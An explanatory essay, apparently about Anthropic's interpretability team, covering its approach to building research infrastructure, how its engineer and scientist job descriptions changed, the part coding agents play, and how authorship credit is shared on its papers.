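The team's rule was to wait for signs of success before investing heavily in infrastructure. It followed this rule when it began working on sparse autoencoders and did not yet know whether they would work. As experiments made the team more confident, it invested more in infrastructure, which allowed larger experiments, and this continued up to its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The team applied the same rule to the full-read shuffle. It could have written a version that would scale to thousands of terabytes, but chose one it could finish quickly.

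A made-up example shows roughly when it saves time to wait until an idea succeeds before building proper infrastructure for it. Suppose the infrastructure takes four weeks to build and one idea in four succeeds. Building it first for every idea takes 16 weeks over four ideas. Waiting takes four weeks, for the one successful idea, plus the time lost to makeshift code. Waiting is therefore faster if the makeshift code wastes less than 12 weeks. If half of all ideas succeeded, the limit would fall from 12 weeks per successful idea to four.

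The lost time is a form of technical debt, and the team let it build up in the shuffle until each run took days. Strad reports from the roundtable that the team considers judging such debt an important skill for its researchers, who have to predict which code they will use once and which they will keep using. Combining the roles probably helps. Adly Templeton and Trenton Bricken tuned the autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity* and also worked with Tom Conerly on the engineering that extended the experiments to large numbers of tokens. They would have felt the delays themselves and could work on them without having to persuade another department that the problem was urgent.

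The calculation assumes that makeshift code is good enough to test every idea fairly. If it isn't, I would expect the rule to do the most harm here.

Bricken and colleagues found that training on more data made features "subjectively 'sharper'" and easier to interpret. A team that had tried autoencoders only on small data sets might have found the features unclear and given up. Anthropic's team avoided this by scaling up in stages. But other ideas may also look useless until they are tested at large scale, and readers can't tell from the published papers how many of those the team dropped too early.

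The team sometimes builds infrastructure before an idea has succeeded. Before settling on autoencoders, it tried to train models whose neurons were seldom active together, hoping each neuron would then have a single meaning. Robert Lasenby built infrastructure to make these experiments easier. Brian Chen then produced models whose neurons typically activated alone but still responded to unrelated things, and the team largely abandoned the approach. The tooling had at least helped the team reach a clear negative answer. Garçon, by contrast, is a general tool for looking inside models and is useful whether or not a particular hypothesis survives, so there was much less reason to wait before building it.

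### Why the tools do not travel easily

Garçon stayed small because it relied on Anthropic's existing systems, but for the same reason others could make little direct use of it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation was "very tied" to the company's model code and infrastructure. They published the design and offered to talk to laboratories that wanted to build something similar.

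In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Neel Nanda writes that after he left the team, he became "extremely frustrated" with the open-source tools available to independent researchers, so he wrote his own library. He says that Garçon heavily inspired its core features, and that Elhage and Chris Olah showed him the value of good infrastructure for exploratory research. He spent his own time rebuilding the idea after he lost access to Garçon, which supports the team's account of it, though he is one of the 25 authors and not a neutral judge.

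TransformerLens lets anyone repeat the basic Garçon experiments on more than 40 open models. In the demonstration, Nanda switches off one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 80 million parameters, and the model's average prediction error on a short text rises from 4.00 to 5.45. The library can also save every activation from a forward pass with one command, an approach that Garçon's developers rejected. This is convenient for small models, but Nanda warns that it can take too much memory for larger ones.

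PySvelte had a similar history, although Anthropic published its code. Anthropic described the code as "totally unsupported" and warned that many features would not work until users wrote their own configuration file. It archived the public copy on 23 December 2021, the day after Garçon's description appeared. Alan Cooney later based another visualisation library, CircuitsVis, on PySvelte, and Nanda's demonstration uses CircuitsVis.

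More recently, Anthropic has tried to make the missing parts easier to supply. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying attention heads. The team released the display and a specification for the two programs that must supply its data, one preparing results in advance and the other responding to live requests. In the code repository, Anthropic's *headvis*, both programs are skeletons with detailed instructions, and the developers suggest that users ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to complete them for their own model. If this works well, it could make moving a tool between laboratories much less work. However, the repository is unmaintained, so users are responsible for whatever Claude writes.

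The public version also lacks some functions that mattered in the research. Luger and colleagues were puzzled by a head that attended between places and people with no obvious pattern. When they typed in their own sentences, they noticed that it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own 98% of the time. The released version does not let users type in sentences, although the repository contains an outline from which they can program this function. Luger and colleagues also left out a function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which they had used to trace where the head got some of its information.

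Outside groups have filled part of the gap. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, had worked with Anthropic to make HeadVis available for 37 models. Neuronpedia has also reported that Anthropic's open-source circuit tracer is no longer limited to a fixed selection of models.

Very large models remain harder to work with. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to apply these techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. It modified an existing inference server, a program that runs a model efficiently for users, to save activations as well. Goodfire says it could then scale its techniques to the whole model in a single overnight run. Its engineers could read about Anthropic's methods, but they had to redo this engineering for a different model and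 different machines.

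## Whom does the team hire, and what still separates the two job titles?

The people who build and use these tools join the team as either research engineers or research scientists. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised both jobs with the same list of duties. It has since rewritten the engineer's job description twice, each time including less research, and has barely changed the scientist's.

### One list of duties in two orders

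In April 2024 Anthropic wanted research scientists to develop methods for reverse-engineering models, design and run experiments, build infrastructure for those experiments, and communicate the results. It described the research engineer role in the same four sentences, but swapped the first and third so that infrastructure came first. Engineers would build it for the whole team, "including yourself", and would also design experiments.

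In both advertisements, Anthropic also stated that it had no boundaries between engineering and research. That sentence is weaker evidence about the team than it seems, because it belongs to a standard passage about the company. It also appears in Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an advertisement from the same month.

The two jobs differed mostly in who could apply. Engineers needed significant software experience and a wish to learn about interpretability. Scientists needed a strong research record in any field and some previous interpretability work. Engineers could work in San Francisco or London, while scientists could also choose New York, Seattle or remote work. Both salaries started at $280,000, but scientists could earn up to $600,000 and engineers up to $520,000.

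Anthropic told only the scientists that research and engineering are "two sides of the same coin" and that everyone on the team writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results. An academic who expects someone else to write the code probably needs to be told this more than a programmer does.

### The engineer's job moves away from experiments

By June 2025 Anthropic was advertising for engineers to "implement and analyze" experiments, where it had previously wanted them to design and run experiments. It had replaced the duties of developing methods and communicating results with making research workflows run reliably at large scale and building tools to help other teams use interpretability to improve model safety. Anthropic asked for 5 to 10 or more years of building software, plus some experience contributing to AI research, which it had not required in 2024. Engineers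 therefore needed more research experience for a job that gave them less say over the research. Anthropic was still using the same job description in January 2026.

An engineer who analyses an experiment has to decide what the result means, so this version still mixed the two roles a good deal. But it no longer mentioned choosing the experiment, which is close to what Chip Huyen considers the scientist's part of the job.

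The second rewrite, between January and April 2026, went much further. Anthropic now wanted engineers to build and maintain the systems for training dictionaries and altering activations, remove bottlenecks, help bring interpretability into safety audits, and design tools that let researchers experiment without running into engineering barriers. The list included no experiments for the engineers themselves to run. Anthropic added that "no research experience is required". It also dropped an interactive visualisation of attention from its examples of projects and added a system for altering a model's activations at scale.

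This job is further from research than the conventional one that Huyen describes, in which the engineer at least runs the experiments.

| Job and date | What the person does with experiments | Main experience required | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, April 2024 | Designs and runs them | Significant software engineering | $280,000–520,000 |
| Scientist, April 2024 | Designs and runs them | Scientific research, some interpretability | $280,000–600,000 |
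| Engineer, January 2026 | Implements and analyses them | 5–10+ years of building software, some AI research | $315,000–560,000 |
| Scientist, January 2026 | Designs and runs them | Scientific research, some interpretability | $315,000–560,000 |
| Scientist, March 2026 | Designs and runs them | Scientific research, some interpretability | $350,000–850,000 |
| Engineer, April 2026 | Builds systems for them | 5–10+ years of building software | $315,000–560,000 |

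By January 2026 Anthropic had added creating and analysing features and circuits to the scientist's four original duties and had removed none. One of the four was building infrastructure, so scientists still had to do some engineering, although engineers no longer had to do research.

Anthropic's job advertisements are inconsistent. In July 2026 Anthropic was still telling prospective scientists that every team member designs and runs experiments, while advertising for engineers with no such duty. The engineer's text is more recent, so it is probably a better guide to what the team now needs. The line about every team member has not changed since at least April 2024, when the team had 17 people, and it may describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

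However, the work may have changed less than the wording. Anthropic wrote each version of the job advertisement to attract different people. In 2024 it wanted flexible engineers, so it had a reason to emphasise research. In 2026 it was addressing people who build the systems for training and running commercial models, and it assured them that the expertise was similar. They might not apply if they thought they needed a research record. An engineer who joins on these terms could still end up running experiments, and the new text doesn't describe engineers who were already on the team.

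Anthropic says it wants more specialists because it now uses interpretability in safety audits of its most advanced models, "with real deadlines". That reason is plausible. If a researcher's makeshift code fails during an exploratory experiment, they lose a day or two. The same failure during an audit could hold up other teams, so it makes more sense to have somebody whose main job is keeping the system running.

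### Pay and publications

In January 2026 Anthropic offered engineers and scientists the same salary range. By the end of March it had raised the scientist's maximum to $850,000, 52% above the engineer's. The difference in 2024 had been 15%.

The higher maximum for scientists means that Anthropic is prepared to pay some of them a higher salary than any engineer it hires through the other advertisement. This suggests that the two titles differ in more than emphasis, though the higher maximum may be meant for a few very senior researchers whom other companies also want to hire. The salary ranges don't show what anyone earns, and they leave out equity, which Anthropic also pays.

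Anthropic also sorts applicants by research output. The scientist's application form has a field for links to publications or other research outputs, and Anthropic directs anyone without them to the engineering job. This would have mattered little when engineers also ran experiments, but now a person with good research ideas and no output yet would be applying for an infrastructure job.

Company-wide, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. It promises them as much influence over the company's direction as anyone else. A person's title therefore depends partly on which interview they are more likely to pass, which may have little to do with their later work. All technical candidates should expect to write code live, whichever title they apply for.

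### How large is the team, and where do its members come from?

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability in the world. Its own team had 17 of them and had hired ten people during 2023.

These numbers help explain the preference for flexible people. Only about 33 people elsewhere were doing this work full-time, so Anthropic could not have grown much by hiring experienced specialists. It had to hire people from other fields and let them learn. The team's 17 people were also divided among three subteams, working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. With fewer than six people on average, each subteam had little room for someone who only wrote data pipelines.

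In its June 2024 hiring drive, Anthropic preferred generalist engineers who could move between building pipelines, running machine-learning experiments and making better use of GPUs. It wanted to hire at least five engineers and two managers, which would have increased the team from 18 people to at least 25 if nobody had left.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a headcount since then. The closest substitute is the byline of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, which has 27 names. This is only a rough guide, because a byline can include people from other teams and leave out members who worked on something else. It suggests that the team had grown by roughly half in nine months, and by October 2026 it could well be larger again. A bigger team has room for more specialists, so growth alone might explain some of the change in the engineer's job.

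The team's 18 members had backgrounds ranging from neuroscience to data visualisation. Anthropic gives proportions only for its whole technical staff, of whom about half have doctorates, about half had no previous experience of machine learning, and some never went to college. A new engineer and a new scientist may therefore both be beginners in machine learning.

### What each side has to learn

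In April 2025 Anthropic published *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, an advice essay by Sam Zimmerman of the interpretability team. Zimmerman starts from the premise that the field needs a combination of skills that few careers provide, and he gives separate advice to engineers and researchers.

People who have mainly worked in engineering, he writes, often need to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the difficulties of basic science. For example, many important questions in interpretability don't have clear answers yet, which an engineer who is used to knowing when a system works may find uncomfortable.

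Academics more often lack experience with large, complicated codebases and fast-paced team research. Zimmerman advises them to write clean code that runs reasonably fast, and to learn more of what Python can do. He also suggests that they fix bugs in established open-source projects, where they will get comments on their fixes from experienced programmers. Many projects label easy problems "good first issue" for newcomers.

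The advice is useful evidence because Zimmerman had little reason to invent the weaknesses. Engineers and researchers evidently arrive with different gaps in their skills, and the team expects each to learn part of the other's job. Zimmerman also describes their purposes slightly differently, calling engineers' skills essential to helping "execute" the research and researchers' backgrounds essential for studying what is inside the models.

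Anthropic now recommends the essay to prospective scientists as preparation for the job, but doesn't include it in the suggested reading for engineers, although half of the advice is for them. This fits the newer advertisement, since someone hired to maintain infrastructure has less need of a course in basic science.

### A manager and a lead who manages nobody

The team also hires managers, and Anthropic has deliberately divided the work of leadership. Anthropic wrote in its April 2024 advertisement for a team manager that each subteam needs expertise in research, engineering, project management and people management, and that leading a larger team in all four was "too much for one person" to do sustainably.

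The team pairs a manager with a technical lead. By default, the manager handles careers, performance, hiring and project planning, and the lead sets the research and technical direction. Anthropic says that other ways of dividing the work have also been successful. The manager helps set priorities but is not mainly responsible for deciding what the team studies.

This division separates management from the technical lead's half of the job, which includes both research and engineering. Anthropic could have paired a head of research with a head of engineering, as a conventional laboratory might. The arrangement it chose seems a more serious commitment to mixing the two than a sentence in a recruiting post, because the company had to organise people's jobs around it.

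By January 2026 the manager's job had become more technical. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* required a background in machine learning or a related technical field, whereas in 2024 a year of technical experience had only been an advantage. The manager would work with the research lead on direction as well as planning, and would need to maintain a deep understanding of the team's technical work. Anthropic described the lead as an "individual contributor", the usual term for an employee who doesn't manage anyone.

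This arrangement lets a good researcher gain influence without becoming a manager. They don't need to become one for the money either, since the manager's salary range was $340,000 to $425,000 at the time, while engineers and scientists could both earn up to $560,000.

It is less clear how many managers the team has hired this way. In both January and May 2026, Anthropic had no open manager posts and was only collecting expressions of interest. In May it encouraged interested managers to consider working as engineers or scientists instead.

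### Do coding agents change the mix?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that writes and runs code on a person's instructions and tries to correct its own mistakes. If a scientist can ask an agent to build a data pipeline, and an engineer can ask one to analyse an experiment, each can do more of the other's work, and the two titles might matter less.

Someone still has to notice when the code is wrong, and finding a mistake like the team's 2021 matrix bug takes knowledge of both the mathematics and the code. If agents make it easy to produce more analyses than people can check, people with both kinds of knowledge become more valuable.

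The main evidence is Anthropic's study of its own staff (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth and examined data on how employees used Claude Code. The company concluded that AI was radically changing software developers' work, and that employees were both hopeful and concerned about this.

According to an outside summary that shares the study's title, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, employees used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% the year before. The estimated gain more than doubled, which the summary wrongly describes as a doubling of productivity. If both estimates compare with working without AI, productivity rose by 25% over the year (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

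Employees would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, a figure that is more interesting for the division of labour than the 60%. This is about a sixth of all their work, if both percentages count work in the same way. Another summary, also called *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, mentions engineers who normally work on servers building user interfaces, and researchers creating visualisations. With an agent, a researcher might not need the ready-made components that PySvelte was built to share.

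Employees also worried that relying on Claude would erode the technical expertise they needed to supervise it well. On a team with mixed roles, people could do a wider range of tasks but understand each of them less well.

These are all employees' estimates of the effect of their own company's product, and they are more than a year old. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about what they gained from AI. Their answers are also self-reports, but METR asked how much more value they were creating, because time saved can differ from value gained when AI changes which tasks people choose.

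One of METR's examples is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes one hour with AI and would have taken 20 hours by hand. The 19-hour difference overstates the gain if the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it. If the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of their ordinary work, the gain is one hour. A researcher who now makes all their own figures has taken on more kinds of work, but their research isn't necessarily going much faster.

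Anthropic's hiring is a different sort of evidence because it costs the company money. In July 2026 Anthropic was still looking for infrastructure engineers with 5 to 10 or more years of experience, at the same pay as a year earlier, and described engineering as a bottleneck. It would presumably have stopped looking if agents had made these engineers unnecessary. Scientists' pay rose, which might mean that scientific judgement has become scarcer as code gets easier to produce, but competition between laboratories would explain the rise just as well.

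Anthropic has also changed what it tells applicants about using AI. In June 2025 it asked applicants, on the form for interpretability engineers, not to use AI assistants when applying. By spring 2026 it said on the forms for both jobs that it was looking for people who "collaborate thoughtfully with Claude", and referred applicants to guidelines on using Claude.

Anthropic does not appear to have published anything about the interpretability team's own use of coding agents, and none of the evidence above covers it. The company had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to *Anthropic*, an organisation chart from the technology news site The Information (Palazzolo, 2026). A team of 27 would be less than 1% of that, so its work could easily differ from the company average. The team has suggested that outsiders use Claude Code to complete HeadVis for their own models, which shows some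 confidence in agents but is weak evidence of how the team itself uses them.

The team has described giving Claude an interpretation task. In Anthropic's research notes for May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner begin with two features that both seemed to represent green. When they suppressed one, a model's answer about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other did not change that answer. The second feature turned out to be about web colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when they asked for the code for green.

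They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 descriptions of the features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. They scored each ranking as

(position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

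so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Using only examples of text that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, which is barely better than guessing. Adding the output tokens that each feature promoted, and the later features it was connected to, improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small test and a newer model might do better. But on this evidence, the team could not simply hand over the reading of features, and it still needed people to run the experiments that revealed the right answers.

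Anthropic may already have better evidence about the team's roles than its job advertisements provide. In the *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for its staff study, Anthropic asked employees which team they were on and whether their role was all research, mostly research, an even split, mostly engineering or all engineering. If enough of the interpretability team replied, their answers would show how members describe their own jobs. Anthropic does not appear to have published those answers.

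## Who did what on the papers, and who gets the credit?

Without those survey answers, the papers' contribution statements are the best evidence of who does what. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an October 2023 paper with 24 authors, has one of the fullest.

### Counting the 2023 paper

The table below sorts the work on that paper into five tasks. Infrastructure is the code for running and measuring experiments. Algorithms covers experiments on the method itself, including approaches the team later abandoned. Analysis means measuring or interpreting features, and the interface is the display where people read them. Writing includes making diagrams.

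A person counts as having worked on a task if Bricken and colleagues credit them with a specific part of it, even as a helper. Leadership, general support and comments on the draft don't count. The table shows everyone who worked on more than one task.

| Person | Infrastructure | Algorithms | Analysis | Interface | Writing or diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton Bricken | yes | yes | yes | yes | appendix |
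| Adly Templeton | yes | yes | yes | – | appendix |
| Tom Henighan | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Brian Chen | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Joshua Batson | – | yes | yes | – | main text, diagrams |
| Adam Jermyn | – | yes | yes | – | main text, diagrams |
| Chris Olah | – | yes | yes | – | main text, diagrams |
| Shan Carter | – | – | yes | yes | diagrams |
| Tristan Hume | yes | yes | – | – | – |

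These nine include all five core contributors marked in the byline. Eleven other authors each worked on one task, six on infrastructure and five on analysis. The last four share one sentence, which covers infrastructure, operational support, labelling features and comments on the draft, so readers cannot tell which of them did what.

Counting tasks can make the roles look more mixed than they were, because someone who analysed features and then wrote about them did two tasks but may have built nothing. A stricter test is whether the same person both built tools (infrastructure or the interface) and analysed features. Five people did: Bricken, Templeton, Henighan, Chen and Carter. Carter's case is marginal, because the analysis was a set of maps that place similar features near each other.

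Some of Bricken and Templeton's work is hard to label as either research or engineering. They wrote much of the training code and introduced a change to the method, called neuron resampling. During training, some of the autoencoder's features stop responding to any text and waste space in the dictionary. Resampling periodically checks for these dead features and resets each one to match an activation that the autoencoder describes badly. Somebody had to notice the dead features in a training run, think about what would revive them, and program the fix.

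Chen, with support from Carter, built the display the team used to read features. He also found the argument against the team's abandoned attempt to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and the next token is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. The model's loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

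- If the neuron switches on only for A, the model is always right about A but has to guess among the other three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron. If a laboratory had hired Chen only to design displays, it might never have asked him about this.

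The team divided the writing more conventionally. Olah, Batson and Jermyn, none of whom worked on infrastructure, drafted most of the main text, the part that most readers would see. Templeton and Bricken drafted the detailed appendix on dictionary learning. All the other authors gave feedback and edited the paper.

### The same count seven months later

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. Under the same counting rule, the figures for mixed work are higher.

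| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the byline | 24 | 26 |
| Worked on more than one task | 9 (38%) | 16 (62%) |
| Built tools and analysed features | 5 (21%) | 10 (38%) |
| Drafted text | 5 (21%) | 10 (38%) |

Some of the increase comes from better record-keeping. The 2024 statement is much longer and includes small jobs, such as a clean-up of the team's code that Templeton organised and nine others joined. If the clean-up is not counted, 15 people worked on more than one task and eight both built tools and analysed features, which is still more than in 2023.

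Who did the writing changed more clearly. Six of the ten people who drafted text had also built tools, again not counting clean-up work. Tom Conerly, whose credited work in 2023 was all infrastructure, coordinated the section on scaling and drafted it with Jack Lindsey. Templeton, the first author, is not among the ten.

Several jobs described earlier can now be matched to people. Jonathan Marcus, with Conerly's help, wrote the scalable shuffle, and Templeton divided the autoencoder among several processors. Bricken proposed a change to the penalty for using features. In 2023 the team had fixed the length of every feature's direction at one. The new version let the lengths vary and used the penalty

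λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Doubling a direction's length and halving its strength now leaves both the approximation and the penalty unchanged, so the lengths no longer need to be fixed. Bricken first tried the idea in a related setting, and Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it improved the autoencoders. In this case the person with the idea and the people who tested it at scale were different, although all three wrote code.

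Other authors specialised. Marcus built the system that coordinated jobs on the computing cluster and worked on several other tools, but did not analyse features or draft any text. Seven authors worked only on analysis, and six of them helped to find features relevant to safety. One of the six, Hume, had worked on infrastructure and algorithms for the 2023 paper. Counting roles on a single paper misses people like him, who change roles between papers.

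The team also divided the work into smaller pieces. Craig Citro identified a feature that responded to errors in code and led the work exploring it. Jermyn drafted the diagrams of Citro's results, and Carter and Lindsey heavily improved them. Four people contributed to this one set of diagrams, and each also worked on other parts of the paper. From 2023 to 2024, individual authors took on more kinds of work, while many of the tasks became narrower.

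### Did specialisation grow after that?

The two papers on attribution graphs appeared on the same day in March 2025. Lindsey and colleagues' contribution statement has separate headings for each paper's case studies, so it appears to cover both papers. It also has separate headings for methodology, infrastructure and the interactive display, whereas methodology and infrastructure shared a main heading in 2023 and 2024. These changes might reflect a firmer division of labour or just a neater way of listing contributions.

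The people at the centre of the project are better evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* marks seven people as core contributors besides Lindsey, the first author: Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen, Chen, Adam Pearce, Nicholas Turner, Citro and Batson. All eight except Gurnee had worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and five of them (Lindsey, Ameisen, Chen, Pearce and Citro) had both built tools and analysed features for it, even without counting the code clean-up. People with mixed roles therefore still held many of the central places in 2025, although the core contributor marks don't show what they did on the new project.

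In July 2026 the team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which is about words that a model is internally disposed to produce but may never write. Liang's (2026) reading-group slides on the paper list 16 authors and mark Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Lindsey as core contributors. Neither Olah nor Carter is among the 16, and only seven of them had also co-written the *Biology* paper.

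The shorter byline could mean a smaller project, a stricter rule for authorship, or tools good enough that fewer people needed to work on them. Pearce, who built much of the feature display in 2024, is listed third. The researchers used an interactive display throughout this project too, and he may have built it, but that is a guess.

If anything, the contribution statements show people specialising less in 2024 than in 2023. The bylines of 2025 and 2026 aren't enough to tell whether this has changed. Anthropic removed experiments from the engineer's job description only in 2026, so engineers hired under the new description may not have had time to appear on many papers.

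### What the marks and the order mean

The papers don't explain how the team decides who gets a core contributor's mark, and the marks differ between papers.

| Paper | Authors | Special marks | Last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | 24 | Five core contributors | Chris Olah |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 | 26 | Two equal contributors | Tom Henighan |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025 | 27 | A lead contributor and seven core contributors | Joshua Batson |
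| Workspace paper, 2026 | 16 | Three core contributors | Jack Lindsey |

"Equal contribution" means that Templeton and Conerly did similar amounts of work. Other people may also have been central, so the table doesn't show that the central group shrank in 2024 and grew again in 2025.

Working on several tasks was not enough to earn the mark either. In the 2023 paper, Henighan, Olah and Carter each worked on three of the five tasks, the same number as three of the core contributors, but none of them has a mark. Henighan also led the project, Olah gave research guidance and Carter managed the team. The team may have reserved the mark for people who did the work full-time, or felt that leaders already had enough recognition.

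Leaders tend to be listed last on the papers. In many sciences that place goes to the head of the laboratory, and Olah was listed last in 2023. Henighan, who led the dictionary learning project, was last in 2024, with Olah just before him. Batson was last in 2025 and Lindsey in 2026. The last place now seems to go to whoever is responsible for the project, so more than one person can build a reputation as a research leader.

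The order of names in the middle of a byline may mean very little. Elhage and colleagues' description of Garçon, the team's tool for looking inside models, lists 25 authors, and the seventh to the nineteenth are in alphabetical order, from Amanda Askell to Kamal Ndousse. The *Biology* paper has a similar run from the eighth to the thirteenth, ending with Templeton. Templeton's place there mostly reflects alphabetical order, so a recruiter could learn little from it about the size of Templeton's contribution.

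The Garçon byline is also surprisingly long for such a small tool. The description occasionally uses "I", so one person probably wrote most of it. Listing everyone generously recognises the colleagues whose systems Garçon relied on, but it makes Elhage's share hard to see. Readers have to look for it in the contribution statement of a different paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

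### Tool builders become authors, and one name stands for many

The main benefit of the team's approach to credit is that people who build things become authors. *Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors, six of whom worked only on infrastructure. One of them, Yifan Wu, imported a public collection of text so that the team could train its models on standard data, work that many laboratories would have acknowledged only in a footnote or not at all.

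Tool builders can also be first authors. Templeton and Conerly share first authorship on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which credits them mostly with work on infrastructure or algorithms. Whatever their job titles were, that fits the claim on Anthropic's careers page that engineers are often first authors.

Informal help could lead to authorship later. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues thanked Ameisen, among others, for helping to explore features. He was an author in 2024 and a core contributor in 2025. Marcus, Sofroniew and Hoagy Cunningham commented on the 2023 draft, and each has since been an author on at least one of the team's papers.

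Researchers and engineers on the interpretability team share credit for its papers, but people elsewhere at Anthropic who support the work are still generally not listed as authors. Templeton and colleagues thank the company's Systems team for supporting the computing cluster, and its Pretraining and Finetuning teams for training the model, but don't name the engineers who did this work. In 2021, by contrast, three people who had helped build Anthropic's training system were listed as authors on the interpretability team's first paper. Anthropic was much smaller then, and naming everyone who contributed indirectly would now be impractical.

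Each author also gets less credit when there are many of them. The recommended short citation for the 2024 paper is "Templeton, et al.", which names only one of its 26 authors. It leaves out Conerly, although the paper describes his contribution as equal to Templeton's. Some of this is unavoidable with such a long byline, but it happens again whenever another paper uses the short citation.

An outsider who wants to assess one person, perhaps for a job, has to read a contribution statement of several pages and work out how much work each verb describes. "Assisted", "supported" and "guided" could each mean an afternoon or several months. Colleagues can fill in the details, so this is probably less of a problem inside Anthropic than for someone applying for a job elsewhere.

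Team members have published few direct remarks about how credit should work, and the clearest one in these papers concerns outsiders. Lee Sharkey and his collaborators had already used sparse autoencoders on a small language model, and Bricken and colleagues write that they "deserve credit" for focusing on the approach when Anthropic's team was exploring it as one of several. According to the contribution statement, Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders within the team and argued for using them. These remarks distinguish the origin of an idea from the decision to pursue it, which a byline cannot do.

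### Two alternatives from other sciences

Particle physicists have faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Thousands of people build and run a detector before anyone can analyse its data. The big collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, generally list all qualified members alphabetically on their main papers, including people who did not work on the analysis. In 2015 two of these collaborations published a joint paper on the Higgs boson's mass that listed more than 5,000 authors.

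This is fair to the people who build instruments, because they get credit for discoveries made years later. But it makes the byline useless for judging individuals, so physicists rely on recommendation letters, talks and internal documents instead. Garçon's byline follows the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with the middle names in alphabetical order. The later interpretability papers instead single out some authors and describe what the others did.

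Many journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, to describe each author's work with up to 14 standard roles, including conceptualisation, software, investigation, visualisation and writing the original draft. Its main advantage for a team like this is that it gives software the same standing as the other roles. Chen's work in 2023 would probably count as software, visualisation and investigation, and perhaps as conceptualisation for the argument about neurons with two meanings.

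CRediT would also make counts like those above easier to repeat, since nobody would have to invent five tasks and decide where a code clean-up belongs. But its categories are coarse. Wu's data import and Templeton's work on dividing the autoencoder among processors could both appear as "software", while the team's own statements make the difference clear with a sentence on each. Publishing both the CRediT roles and the statements would be a sensible compromise, because the roles are easy to search and the statements are more informative.

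### What publishing on its own website does to credit

The team publishes mainly on its own website, so people can get credit even for the work of publishing. Citro and Pearce developed the software that turned the 2024 paper into an interactive web page, and by 2025 the contribution statement included the heading "paper writing, infrastructure, and review".

The website also gives people credit for smaller pieces of work. By July 2026 Anthropic had published 19 collections of short research notes under the title *Circuits Updates*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites four of these notes, each written by one to four people. Lindsey alone wrote the one on how strongly dictionary features influence a model's behaviour. An outsider trying to assess a team member could find a note like this more useful than eleventh place in a famous paper's author list.

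However, no journal editor checks the details, and the ready-made citations that other researchers copy into their own papers contain mistakes. The citation for *Towards Monosemanticity* lists 25 authors, but the byline lists 24. The extra name is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the paper thanks for helping to explore features but does not mention in the contribution statement. The reference list of *Scaling Monosemanticity* repeats the error.

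The entry for *Scaling Monosemanticity* has the opposite problem. It lists only 22 of the 26 people in the byline, leaving out Alex Tamkin, Esin Durmus, Hume and Francesco Mosconi. These four are half of the eight people credited with helping to find the safety-relevant features, and anyone who copies the entry leaves them out too. The omission is probably an accident, and somebody may have written the entry before the byline was final. The *Biology* entry has all 27 names.

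*Scaling Monosemanticity* reached arXiv, the open archive where machine-learning researchers usually post their papers, in May 2026, two years after it appeared on the team's website. The archived version still has the 22-name entry. Before May 2026, a search of the archive for Conerly's work would have missed this paper, on which he is joint first author. The delay probably did him little harm within interpretability, where people already knew the paper. Such a delay could matter more to a less prominent author who moves to a university or a different area of research, where people may not know the website.

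The team's replacement for peer review also affects who gets credit. Journal reviewers are usually anonymous, but Lindsey and colleagues name and thank 35 people for reviewing an early version of the *Biology* paper. Some were colleagues, and others, including Neel Nanda and Sharkey, worked elsewhere. The 2024 paper thanks only five people for reviewing the draft, and at least one of them, Stuart Ritchie, worked on Anthropic's communications. Outside scrutiny before publication therefore seems to vary by project, and the authors choose whom to ask.

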